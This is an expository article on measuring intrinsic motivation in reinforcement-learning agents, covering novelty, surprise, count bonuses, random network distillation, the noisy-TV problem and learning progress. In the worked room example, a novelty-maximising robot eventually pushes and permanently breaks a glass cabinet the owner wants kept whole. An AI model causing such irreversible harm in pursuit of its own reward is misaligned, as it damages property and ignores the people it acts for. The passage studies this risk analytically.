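# Measuring intrinsic motivation in artificial agents, and keeping the goals they set themselves in line with human values

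## What intrinsic motivation means for a machine

In psychology, intrinsic motivation is the motivation to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have tried to give learning programs something similar. For example, they reward a program for encountering something new or for getting better at predicting what will happen, whether or not this helps with any task. Some of these programs also choose their own goals. This work raises the question of what the numbers inside such a program measure. It also raises a safety question, because people may not want what the program sets out to do.

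The standard definition of intrinsic motivation comes from psychology. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, Ryan and Deci (2000) define it as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A person is extrinsically motivated when they act to get an outcome outside the activity, such as a good grade.

The idea of intrinsic motivation arose as an objection to theories, dominant from the 1940s to the 1960s, that traced behaviour to bodily needs or outside rewards. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, collects evidence against those theories. Hungry rats sometimes explored unfamiliar spaces when they could have eaten, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles for no reward. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance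 to learn that exploring leads to food, which suggests that such learning doesn't explain the animals' behaviour either.

Ryan and Deci describe two common ways of measuring intrinsic motivation in people. In the "free choice" method, participants work on a task under varying conditions, for example with or without a reward. The experimenter then tells them that the work is over and leaves them alone with the task and some distractions. The experimenter treats more time spent on the task as a sign of greater intrinsic motivation. In the other method, participants rate how interesting and enjoyable they found the activity. Both measures are indirect, because intrinsic motivation is defined in terms of satisfaction, which the researcher has to infer from the time spent or the rating.

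### From satisfaction to a number

A program has no obvious counterpart to satisfaction, so computer scientists needed a substitute they could compute. They fitted it into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as moving an arm. It then receives a reward, which here means a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that links observations to actions. Learning changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent can expect in future, usually counting later rewards for less than early ones. Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the agent's actions.

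Barto cautions that the agent is, strictly, only the component of a robot that learns from reward, not the whole robot. The agent's environment includes both the outside world and the rest of the robot, including the "critic", which issues the reward. All reward signals therefore arise inside the robot, much as an animal's brain produces the signals that a pat on the head sets off. This means that coming from inside the robot cannot be what makes a reward intrinsic.

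The usual way of combining the two sorts of reward is to add them. In the version that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives for a single time step:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The extrinsic reward, such as points in a game, is for success at a task that someone set. The agent generates the intrinsic reward from its own experience or learning, and the weight β balances the two. The learning mechanism does not need to change. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose 1991 work started this line of research, pointed out that the mechanism for ordinary goal-directed learning could also be used for curiosity.

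Researchers still have to decide which formulas count as intrinsic motivation. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) read the psychologists' accounts in reinforcement-learning terms and found them "not operational and even sometimes inconsistent". They offered a replacement in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, building on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who had observed that novelty, surprise, complexity and ambiguity all depend on comparing pieces of information, such as an outcome with an expectation. Oudeyer and Kaplan define an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on such comparisons, whatever the information is about. This definition covers a robot that seeks surprising situations of any sort, but not one that seeks its charging station, because the second robot's reward works only if somebody has marked one sensor as the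 battery gauge.

The definition has some consequences that may look odd. A child who does homework to get a dream job is extrinsically motivated, even though the motive comes from within. Oudeyer and Kaplan also accept that a reward for very predictable situations counts as intrinsic, although it would hardly make an agent explore. Other researchers define intrinsic motivation differently. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires only that the agent can compute the reward from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. Under that definition, a reward based on the battery gauge would seem to count as intrinsic.

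The formulas for intrinsic motivation in machines do not represent enjoyment or any other feeling, and Barto notes that the standard theory of reinforcement learning does not address how anything feels. The formulas also leave out an effect that psychologists care about. Ryan and Deci report that when people expect a tangible reward for performing a task, their intrinsic motivation for it tends to fall. In the sum above, a larger extrinsic reward does not change the formula for the intrinsic one.

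### Predicting and achieving

Most intrinsic rewards are either knowledge-based or competence-based. A knowledge-based reward depends on how what happened compares with what the agent knew or expected. With a competence-based reward, the agent sets itself a goal and tries to reach it, and the reward depends on how the result compares with that goal. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) observe in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that designers often add knowledge-based rewards to help an agent through a task in which extrinsic reward is rare, and use competence-based rewards more to build a repertoire of skills where there is no set task. Colas and colleagues call agents that represent, generate and pursue their own goals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end".

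Skill at predicting and skill at achieving do not always go together. A robot might forecast the weather well but be unable to change it, or learn by trial and error to hit a target without making an explicit forecast. Researchers disagree about which skill matters more. Barto holds that control must have played the larger part in the evolution of cognition, and that prediction is useful because it helps with control, as when people who expect rain carry an umbrella. Schmidhuber holds roughly the reverse, that control results from behaviour directed at improving a predictive model. Barto left the dispute open, and he doubted that any single principle would account for all of intrinsic motivation. Anyone who combines the two skills into a single score would have to decide how much weight to give each.

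Some measures fit the division badly. Empowerment, for example, measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it will later observe. It involves no goals, and Oudeyer and Kaplan group it with the knowledge-based measures, although it sounds like a matter of control.

### A continuum of rewards

There may be no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, reach this view by asking where reward functions, the rules that assign reward, come from. In animals, they come from evolution. Eating is rewarding because it contributed to reproductive success, and exploring is probably rewarding for the same reason. Curiosity is then the proximate cause of exploring and evolutionary fitness is the ultimate cause, in the terms that Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) take from biology in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment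 as Intrinsic Motivation*.

Barto and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent in a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of its corners. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and act in the next time step, while the box was half-open, before the food escaped. The researchers counted the food eaten as the agent's "fitness", a stand-in for reproductive success, but the agent learned from a separate reward function. They tried 54,000 reward functions, which based rewards on whether the agent was hungry and whether the boxes were open, half-open or closed, and looked for the one whose agents ate most over a lifetime.

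The best reward function rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. When the boxes contained food throughout, it gave 0.7 or 0.3 to an agent that had just eaten. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 whenever a box was half-open, which happens only just after the agent has opened it. All other hungry states scored slightly below zero. In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best function again favoured opening boxes, but by a smaller margin, giving −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 for other hungry states. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, so it had already learned how to get the food when it arrived. Agents whose reward depended only on eating ate less in both versions. In the second, they mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close.

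Barto and colleagues conclude that there are "no hard and fast features" that separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Opening an empty box looks like play, and a reward for eating looks plainly extrinsic, but both entered the reward function because they raised fitness. In their view, the two differ only in how directly they are connected to fitness. They place rewards on a continuum, from those closely tied to evolutionary success to those with a long and uncertain link to it. Barto compares this with basic and applied research, which can be hard to tell apart by looking only at what the scientist is doing.

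If that is right, judging how intrinsic a reward is requires knowing what counts as success for the agent, and in which environments, as well as what the reward is for. If the experimenters had defined fitness as the number of boxes opened, the reward for opening a box would have been as extrinsic as the reward for food. For artificial agents, the designer takes the place of evolution, and a designer who adds a novelty bonus to a game-playing program may well do so to raise its score.

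The argument conflicts with Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition. The reward for a half-open box, the argument's central example, is a fixed number attached to one kind of observation. It depends on what the observation means and stays the same however much the agent learns, so by their test it is not intrinsic. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023) would presumably agree, since *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes extrinsic reward as the output of a static function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience. Barto slightly reduces the disagreement by arguing that an animal carries its memory and expectations into every environment, so one would expect evolution to favour rewards that depend on them, including rewards for surprise. He also thinks the psychologists' distinction is still useful, whatever its formal problems.

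It is more sensible to measure something definite, such as how rare a situation is or how fast the agent's errors fall, than to look for an amount of intrinsicness. "Intrinsic" then means only that the number comes from the agent's own experience or learning. Calling the number a measure of curiosity requires further evidence.

### What a measurement could be a measurement of

Researchers who say they quantify intrinsic motivation may be doing any of three things. Often they are computing a reward signal that a designer built into the agent. The program calculates the size of this signal at every step, so the hard part is choosing a good formula. Salge and colleagues want a formula that is independent of any task and computable from the agent's own point of view. It should also apply to different sensors and bodies without retuning, but still reflect which body the agent has.

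Researchers can also infer motivation from behaviour, without examining the program's internals, as the free-choice experiments do with people. An agent's behaviour may not match its built-in signal. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows this with an imaginary machine whose alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display that produces random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows.

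Viteri and colleagues judge exploration without reference to any reward. One way of acting explores at least as well as another if, in every world the agent might be in, its record of events is enough to simulate the record the other would have produced. By this standard, inspecting is better than playing. The inspecting agent's record is enough to imitate the display, but the playing agent can never be certain, however long it waits, that a silent alarm will stay silent. Yet an agent that maximises a reward for surprise chooses to play, as does one that maximises a standard novelty reward over a long enough period. Both maximise their intrinsic reward but learn less than they could have by inspecting.

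The case furthest from the original formulas is a trained model that never received an intrinsic reward. The main example is large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had models report how motivating they found various tasks. The models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher, and higher ratings were associated with better performance and more effort. Descriptions that made a task sound unrewarding lowered both the ratings and the results. With no built-in signal to check the ratings against, the researchers take what they call a purely behavioural perspective and do not claim that motivation exists as a state inside the model. The models' training text also contains a great deal about what people enjoy and avoid, which might account for some of the agreement between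 ratings and choices.

### A room with four objects

The measures are easier to compare on one small example. Suppose a robot is in a room with four objects. It can act on them and observe what happens, and it has a world model that predicts what it will observe next.

- A lamp goes on and off with its switch, every time.
- A screen shows one of 16 patterns at random, all equally likely, whatever the robot does.
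- A puzzle box behaves in a way that the robot can learn. Over successive blocks of ten trials, the share of the robot's predictions that turn out wrong is 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Once open, the box offers a choice of four tools.
- A glass cabinet breaks for good if the robot pushes it.

The owner of the room would presumably like the cabinet to stay whole, but the robot's intrinsic reward doesn't reflect that preference unless a designer adds it.

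## Novelty and prediction error

Novelty and prediction error are the simplest knowledge-based rewards. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) distinguishes novelty, which an agent detects by checking an observation against memory, from surprise, which comes from a mismatch with an expectation. People often use "novel" and "surprising" interchangeably, but a familiar observation can still be surprising. For example, someone who has just pressed the unlock button on a key fob is surprised to find the car door locked, even though they have seen locked car doors before.

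Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, give both ideas a formula:

novelty = −log p(s)

surprise = −log p(s′ | s, a)

In the first formula, p(s) is the share of the agent's experience so far spent in situation s. In the second, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability the agent's world model gave to s′ as the result of taking action a in situation s. Novelty is therefore a property of situations, while surprise is a property of transitions between them. *Novelty is not surprise* stresses that novelty also doesn't depend on what a world model predicts.

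Novelty can be high while surprise is low, and vice versa. If the bulb in the robot's lamp fails, the lamp stays dark when the robot flips the switch. A dark lamp is familiar, but if the world model gave this outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000, the surprise is about 10 bits (using base-2 logarithms). Now suppose the world model has learned about glass elsewhere and gives a 0.99 probability that the cabinet will break when pushed. The first broken cabinet is then entirely novel but carries only 0.014 bits of surprise. A world model that generalises well can thus predict something absent from the agent's memory. Barto and colleagues suggest that an agent could not do this, and that surprise may therefore always accompany novelty.

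They also object to equating novelty with low probability, as both the formula above and much of machine learning do. Such formulas measure rarity, and a rare event need not be novel. If an event happened once, years ago, and is still vividly remembered, its return would be improbable but not novel in the ordinary sense.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward is the count bonus, 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in a situation, including the present visit. The first visit earns 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. The bonus uses a square root because an agent's uncertainty about an action's outcome shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) note in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. The margin of error in an opinion poll shrinks in much the same way as more people are asked. In small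 environments, there is a proven limit on how far an agent with this kind of bonus can fall short of the best policy.

After 1,600 looks at the screen, the robot has seen each of the 16 patterns about 100 times, so the bonus for a look has dropped to about 0.1. Breaking the cabinet would still earn 1, the highest bonus in the room, because it has never happened. A robot that maximises the count bonus will therefore eventually push the cabinet. If the screen had so many patterns that none ever repeated, the bonus for each look would also stay at about 1.

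Defining novelty as −log p(s) gives a different result for the ordinary screen. Suppose the robot divides its time equally between the screen and the lamp, and the lamp is lit half the times the robot looks at it. Each screen pattern then makes up 1/32 of the robot's experience and has a novelty of 5 bits, while the lit lamp makes up 1/4 and has 2 bits. Both values stay the same after ten times as many looks. The count bonuses shrink, but the bonus for a screen pattern remains about 2.8 times the bonus for the lit lamp. This helps explain why, as Modirshanechi and colleagues report, novelty-seeking agents can stay attracted to randomness, as surprise-seeking agents do.

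Exact counts are of little use to a robot with a camera, because it almost never receives the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts, which they derived from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible image on the basis of the images so far. The calculation has three steps:

1. Record the probability ρ that the model gives to the current image.
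2. Train the model on that image and record the new probability, ρ′.
3. Find the count N̂ and the total n̂ for which ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

The solution is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image once more hardly changes the probability the model assigns to it, the pseudo-count is high, because the model has already learned from plenty of evidence about that image. For one of the screen's patterns, a model that only tallies images has ρ = 100/1,600 and ρ′ = 101/1,601, and the formula returns exactly 100. Pseudo-counts are more useful than true counts when the robot sees the lamp from a slightly new angle. The true count of that image is zero, but a model that has learned from similar images might raise the image's probability from 0.020 to 0.021, which gives a pseudo-count of about 20.

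Bellemare and colleagues tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and most published agents of the time scored close to zero. Their agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation also estimates novelty, but without a density model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, built it from two neural networks:

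1. The target network has random weights and never learns. It converts each observation into a list of numbers.
2. The predictor network receives the same observation and tries to produce the same list. It trains on the observations that the agent meets.
3. The bonus is the squared distance between the two lists.

The target's outputs have no meaning of their own. The method relies on neural networks usually making smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error suggests that the agent has seen little like the current observation. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but not the total, then measured the error on new images of the other digit. The more examples of that digit a predictor had trained on, the smaller its error. The test also indicated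 that ordinary training does not teach a predictor to match the target on every possible input, which is possible in principle and would remove the bonus everywhere.

The bonus is the predictor's error in matching the target's output for the current observation, not in forecasting the next one. The target's output for a given observation never changes. Once the predictor has learned that output for each of the screen's 16 patterns, the robot gets almost no bonus for watching the screen, even though the order of the patterns remains unpredictable.

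This protection fails if the patterns never repeat. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) placed an agent in a maze and let it switch at any moment to watching a television that showed fresh white noise. Random network distillation gave a higher bonus for watching the television than for any other situation compared.

The method was a large advance in 2018. It averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus helped mainly with short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any one door. To finish the level, the agent has to leave two easy doors shut and save two keys for the last two doors, which the bonus rarely led it to do.

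### Surprisal and the choice of what to predict

Surprisal is the standard name for −log p(s′ | s, a). An outcome to which the world model assigned probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 has 4 bits. Once the robot has learned how the lamp works, flipping the switch yields 0 bits. Each look at the screen yields 4 bits, however often the robot looks. If the world model gives the cabinet an even chance of breaking, a push yields 1 bit whether or not it breaks. A robot that maximises surprisal would then watch the screen and leave the cabinet alone, while one that maximises the count bonus would push the cabinet and ignore the screen.

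Simpler measures of error give the same result. The robot mispredicts the puzzle box 70% of the time at first and less often later, but it mispredicts the screen 15 times in 16 (94%) however long it practises. A reward for wrong predictions therefore favours the screen from the start, although the robot can learn only from the box.

Many agents predict numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and use the squared distance between prediction and outcome as their reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that this is a special case of surprisal, where the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width. The negative logarithm of that curve is the squared error multiplied by one constant, plus another.

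In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) imagine an agent that tries to predict every pixel as it watches leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high even though the leaves don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues argue that an agent should predict only things it can control and things that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else.

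Their intrinsic curiosity module tries to achieve this by predicting features, a compressed description of the observation that the module learns for itself. One network encodes two successive observations as features, φ(s) and φ(s′), and an "inverse model" uses them to work out which action the agent took in between. Training on this task gives the network a reason to keep whatever reveals the agent's action, and no reason to keep the leaves. A "forward model" then takes φ(s) and the action and predicts φ(s′). The reward is proportional to the forward model's squared error:

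intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖²

Here η is only a scaling factor. Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a three-dimensional maze where the only extrinsic reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started about 350 steps away, it learned to reach the vest perfectly in 66% of runs. Agents that predicted pixels and agents without curiosity never succeeded. The researchers ran each method only three times, so the percentage is rough, but the difference between the methods is clear.

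However, the large-scale study notes that the features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. The other driver's vehicle could be one of them, since its movements may reveal little about the agent's own actions.

### The noisy-TV problem

The noisy-TV problem is the attraction of some curious agents to randomness that can never be learned. A standard identity from information theory shows where it comes from. If outcomes occur with probabilities p and the world model assigns them probabilities q, then

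average surprisal = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, the randomness of the outcomes. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Learning can reduce the divergence to zero but cannot reduce the entropy. A robot that initially assigns equal probability to the switch leaving the lamp on or off has an average surprisal of 1 bit, all of it divergence, which soon disappears as the robot learns. The screen's 4 bits are all entropy. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data would remove it and aleatoric if it would remain. A reward for surprisal adds the two together, so an agent that has learned everything it can will seek out whatever is most random.

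*Beyond Noisy-TVs* gives a version for agents that predict numerical observations:

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

The next observation, o′, consists of a part g that depends on the new situation and the action, and noise ε that is independent of both. Even a perfect model can predict only g. If the noise has a mean of zero, the model's squared error averages the variance of ε, so noisier observations produce larger rewards.

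A poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for its task or missing information can have the same effect as a truly random environment, as Burda and colleagues observe in the large-scale study. Researchers came across a case by accident while testing random network distillation. For comparison, they trained an agent on Montezuma's Revenge with a reward for errors in predicting the next observation, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, with an average score of 400. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent near the boundary could not predict which room it would be in next.

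The effect of noise depends on whether the agent can trigger it or only watch it. Pathak and colleagues tested noise that the agent could only watch, by replacing 40% of its view with white noise. The curiosity module still achieved a perfect score, while the agent that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. This is the expected result, since noise that the agent's actions don't affect is no help in working out what those actions were. But if the agent had a remote control for a screen, a change of picture would show that it had pressed the button. Training would then favor features that include the picture, and the forward model would have to predict it.

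The original demonstration, in the large-scale study of 2018, used noise that the agent could trigger. The researchers took a nine-room maze with a reward in the last room, which agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach. They then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, both with random features and with the features from Pathak's module. Later accounts can overstate the result. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes an agent that learns to switch channels forever instead of moving, but the original study reports that, given enough time, agents sometimes learned to collect the reward consistently.

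More recent experiments have reproduced both cases. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels visited far fewer places when one of its actions switched on a noisy television. An agent that subtracted an estimate of the noise from its reward was almost unaffected. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) tested noise that the agent could only watch. An agent with a random network distillation bonus spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as a goal-directed agent without one, even after it had found the goal. Yet the noise lowered its success rate by only about 11%, against 8% for the other agent, so an agent can be drawn to noise without failing at the task. Other remedies reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of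 for the size of its errors.

### Encoding, fading and scale

Every measure here depends on how the agent encodes its observations. If the robot's encoding records only which object is in front of it, the screen's 16 patterns count as one observation, and after 1,600 looks the count bonus is 0.025 instead of 0.1. If the camera image includes a clock that shows the date and time to the second, hardly any observation repeats, and the bonus stays close to 1 for everything in the room. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) applied the same novelty formula to two types of agent. One used a hand-made encoding of position and direction, while the other learned its encoding from images, so what counted as the same situation could change as it explored.

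Burda and colleagues compared several encodings for prediction error in the large-scale study. They wanted features that were compact, kept all the important information and did not shift during training, but none of their options clearly had all three properties. Raw pixels keep everything and never shift, but agents that predicted them performed badly in every environment. Features from a fixed random network did surprisingly well, and features from an inverse model beat them in only 55% of Atari games. Inverse-model features had a clearer advantage when agents trained on a daytime level of Super Mario Bros. moved to a night-time one, because learning carried over with them but not with random features.

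A bonus can also fade before the agent has finished exploring a region. After 40 trials with the puzzle box, the count bonus for seeing it has fallen to 0.16, whether or not the robot has tried any of the tools inside. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists a similar problem as a serious drawback of random network distillation: the predictor eventually matches the target so well that the signal disappears. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros., and it covered an average distance of 319 on the third. After further training there on curiosity alone, it covered only 97.5. It could not get past one difficult point and could already predict everything up to that point, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated.

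Finally, the scores of two agents with different models are not comparable. If one robot gets 1 bit from the lamp and another gets 0, the first scores higher because it hasn't learned how the switch works, not because it is more curious. Units also affect the scores. When a model predicts a position as a bell curve, recording the position in millimetres instead of centimetres adds 3.3 bits to every surprisal.

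Pseudo-counts have the same difficulty. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, Bellemare and colleagues found that the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and that the ratio between the pseudo-counts for the two sides of the road was also wrong. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory requires the density model to learn more slowly over time. A model that breaks this rule may still guide exploration well, but its pseudo-counts no longer correspond to numbers of visits.

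The size of the bonus in random network distillation varies so much between environments, and over time, that Burda and colleagues divided it by a running estimate of how much the agent's intrinsic returns vary. This makes training more stable, but it also means that a bonus of 2 in one agent and 1 in another doesn't show which has met the rarer situation. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) still treats the inconsistency of the bonus as a problem, and proposes drawing random targets from a normal distribution instead of using fixed ones.

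## Information gain and learning progress

One solution to the noisy-TV problem is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for watching pure noise, because its error never falls, or for repeating an activity it has fully learned.

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) recounts that his first curious program, in 1990, received a reward in proportion to its predictor's errors, on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its errors were high. In 1991 he began rewarding the improvement itself, using an extra network that learned to predict how much the predictor would change. Noise changed the predictor in varying directions, with little net effect in the long run, and the extra network could learn to expect little change from it.

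A similar argument applies to novelty. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, point out that the world is full of novel things, but few of them offer anything to learn. An infant could try to predict the movement of the walls, the colour of the next car to pass the window, or where its hand will go when it moves its arm. Practice improves only the predictions about the hand, because the walls are too easy to predict and the colour of the car, though novel, is unlearnable.

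### Information gain

Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its world works. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates these probabilities when it sees an outcome. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs:

information gain = D(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

Before acting, the agent doesn't know which outcome it will see, so it uses the expected gain. This is the average gain over the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent considers each one.

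The calculation is simple if the robot learns by counting. Suppose it keeps a count for each possible outcome, starts every count at 1, and adds 1 whenever that outcome occurs. If outcome k has count n_k and all the counts add up to n, the robot gives k the probability n_k/n. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which represents the robot's uncertainty about the true probabilities. Starting every count at 1 treats all possible sets of probabilities as equally likely. When the robot observes outcome k,

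information gain = ln(n/n_k) − [1/(n_k + 1) + 1/(n_k + 2) + … + 1/n]

Dividing the result by ln 2, or 0.693, converts it to bits. The first term is the surprisal of the outcome. The sum in brackets is the surprisal the outcome would have had for someone who knew the true probabilities, averaged over the robot's updated beliefs about those probabilities. Subtracting it leaves only the surprise that learning can remove.

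The first time the robot flips the lamp's switch, there are two possible outcomes, each with a count of 1. The gain is ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.193, or 0.279 bits, whichever outcome occurs. The other values follow in the same way:

| Next observation | Expected surprisal (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp, first flip | 1 | 0.279 |
| Lamp, tenth flip | 0.44 | 0.055 |
| Screen, first look | 4 | 0.565 |
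| Screen, after 100 sightings of each pattern | 4 | 0.007 |

The expected information gain from the first look at the screen is about twice that from the first flip of the switch, because the screen has 16 unknown probabilities. After 1,600 looks, the expected gain is almost zero, while the surprisal is still 4 bits. Rewarding information gain therefore doesn't prevent the robot from watching noise at first, but it removes the reason to continue. When the number of observations n is large, the expected gain falls roughly as 1/n, faster than the count bonus, which falls as 1/√n.

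Calculating beliefs exactly is practical only in small worlds. A neural network can have millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can calculate a full probability distribution over them. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* notes that the usual approximations require a lot of computation and are hard to apply to images. The calculation also assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the right one. For example, a robot that had ruled out randomness in advance could keep revising its theory of the screen forever.

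### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's later version measures improvement by the length of the agent's records. A model that predicts well can also compress data, because it can give short codes to the outcomes it considers likely. The reward is the number of bits that an improvement saves:

reward = bits the old compressor needs − bits the new compressor needs

Suppose the robot treats the lamp as a coin toss and records 1,000 flips of the switch, which takes 1,000 bits. Once it discovers that the lamp follows the switch, it needs to store little more than that rule, so its reward for the discovery is nearly 1,000 bits. A record of 1,000 looks at the screen takes 4,000 bits however long the robot studies it, so the screen brings no such reward. Permanent darkness is just as boring in Schmidhuber's theory, because its record is already about as short as it can be.

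What counts as noise depends on the compressor. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which look random to a program that learns only statistical patterns, although a short program can calculate them. If the screen's 16 patterns followed the digits of π in base 16, a robot that learned only statistical patterns would find only noise, while a robot that could find the short program could make a large discovery.

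The old and new compressors must be tested on the same data, because otherwise a run of easy observations would look like an improvement. Schmidhuber uses the agent's entire history. The disadvantage is the computation needed to go through that history again after each change, and he lists as a task for future research finding ways to measure progress accurately with less computation.

### Learning progress between two windows

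A cheaper method compares recent errors with slightly older ones:

learning progress = mean error in the earlier window − mean error in the later window

With windows of ten trials, the robot's errors on the puzzle box are 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so its progress is 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the error then stays at 0.1, progress is zero. The rewards add up to 0.6, the total fall in error. The lamp yields almost no reward, because the robot learns how the switch works within the first few trials of the first window. This measure misses most of what an agent learns very quickly.

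The screen should yield zero progress, but only its long-run average is zero. Each guess is wrong with probability 15/16, so the variance of one trial is 15/16 × 1/16 = 0.059. The mean of ten trials has a tenth of that variance, and the difference between two such means has twice the variance of one mean, or 0.0117. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.11, which is as large as the puzzle's last real gain. In about 30% of comparisons, the screen will seem to yield progress of 0.1 or more purely by chance.

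Longer windows reduce the noise but delay the signal. With windows of 100 trials, the standard deviation for the screen falls to 0.034. The average error on the puzzle box would be 0.20 in the first window and 0.10 in the second, so the robot would register progress of 0.10 after 200 trials, although it had stopped improving after about 40. Another option is to measure error by surprisal. If the robot has learned that all the patterns are equally likely, every look has a surprisal of exactly 4 bits and the false progress disappears.

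Researchers still set the window by hand. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) estimates progress on each training task as the slope of a line through at most seven success rates from the last 12 rounds of training. If the agent hasn't practised a task recently, the program keeps the old estimate, which may be out of date. *TEACH* (2025) instead addresses noise in the agent's estimates of its future reward, and uses the variance of those estimates over time as the sign of learning. But noise alone also makes the estimates vary, so this measure can also count noise as learning.

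### Dividing the world into regions

The two windows also need to cover the same kind of activity. Suppose the robot keeps one list of errors for everything it does, and turns from the screen to the lamp after learning how the switch works. Its error falls from 0.94 to 0. This counts as progress of 0.94, three times the puzzle's best result, although the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, warn that such a robot would concentrate on sudden switches between activities. Their algorithm measures progress separately for each kind of situation, and the robot works out the kinds for itself:

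1. The robot stores each experience as a list of numbers describing what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region contains too many experiences (about 250), the algorithm splits it in two. It chooses the sensor reading or motor setting, and the cut-off value, that make the outcomes within each part most alike.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors. New regions inherit the list of the region they came from.
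4. The algorithm averages about 25 recent errors in a region and compares the result with the same average from 15 trials earlier. The fall is the region's learning progress.
5. The robot considers a range of possible actions and usually chooses the one whose region has recently shown the most progress. It sometimes acts at random, which lets it detect progress elsewhere.

With averages of this length, false progress on the screen has a standard deviation of about 0.05, half that with windows of ten.

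Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to predict its distance from a toy. The robot controlled the toy with the pitch of the sounds it made. One range of pitches made the toy move at random, another made it jump to the robot, and a third made it stand still. When the toy stood still, its distance depended on how the robot moved, which was harder to learn than the distance after a jump. After about 250 random actions, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump. It later switched to keeping the toy still, and rarely chose the pitches that made the toy move at random.

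Over 100 runs, the curious robot learned the harder case about 2.6 times as fast as one that always acted at random. The random robot was ahead at first because the curious one spent much of its first 3,000 actions on the easy case.

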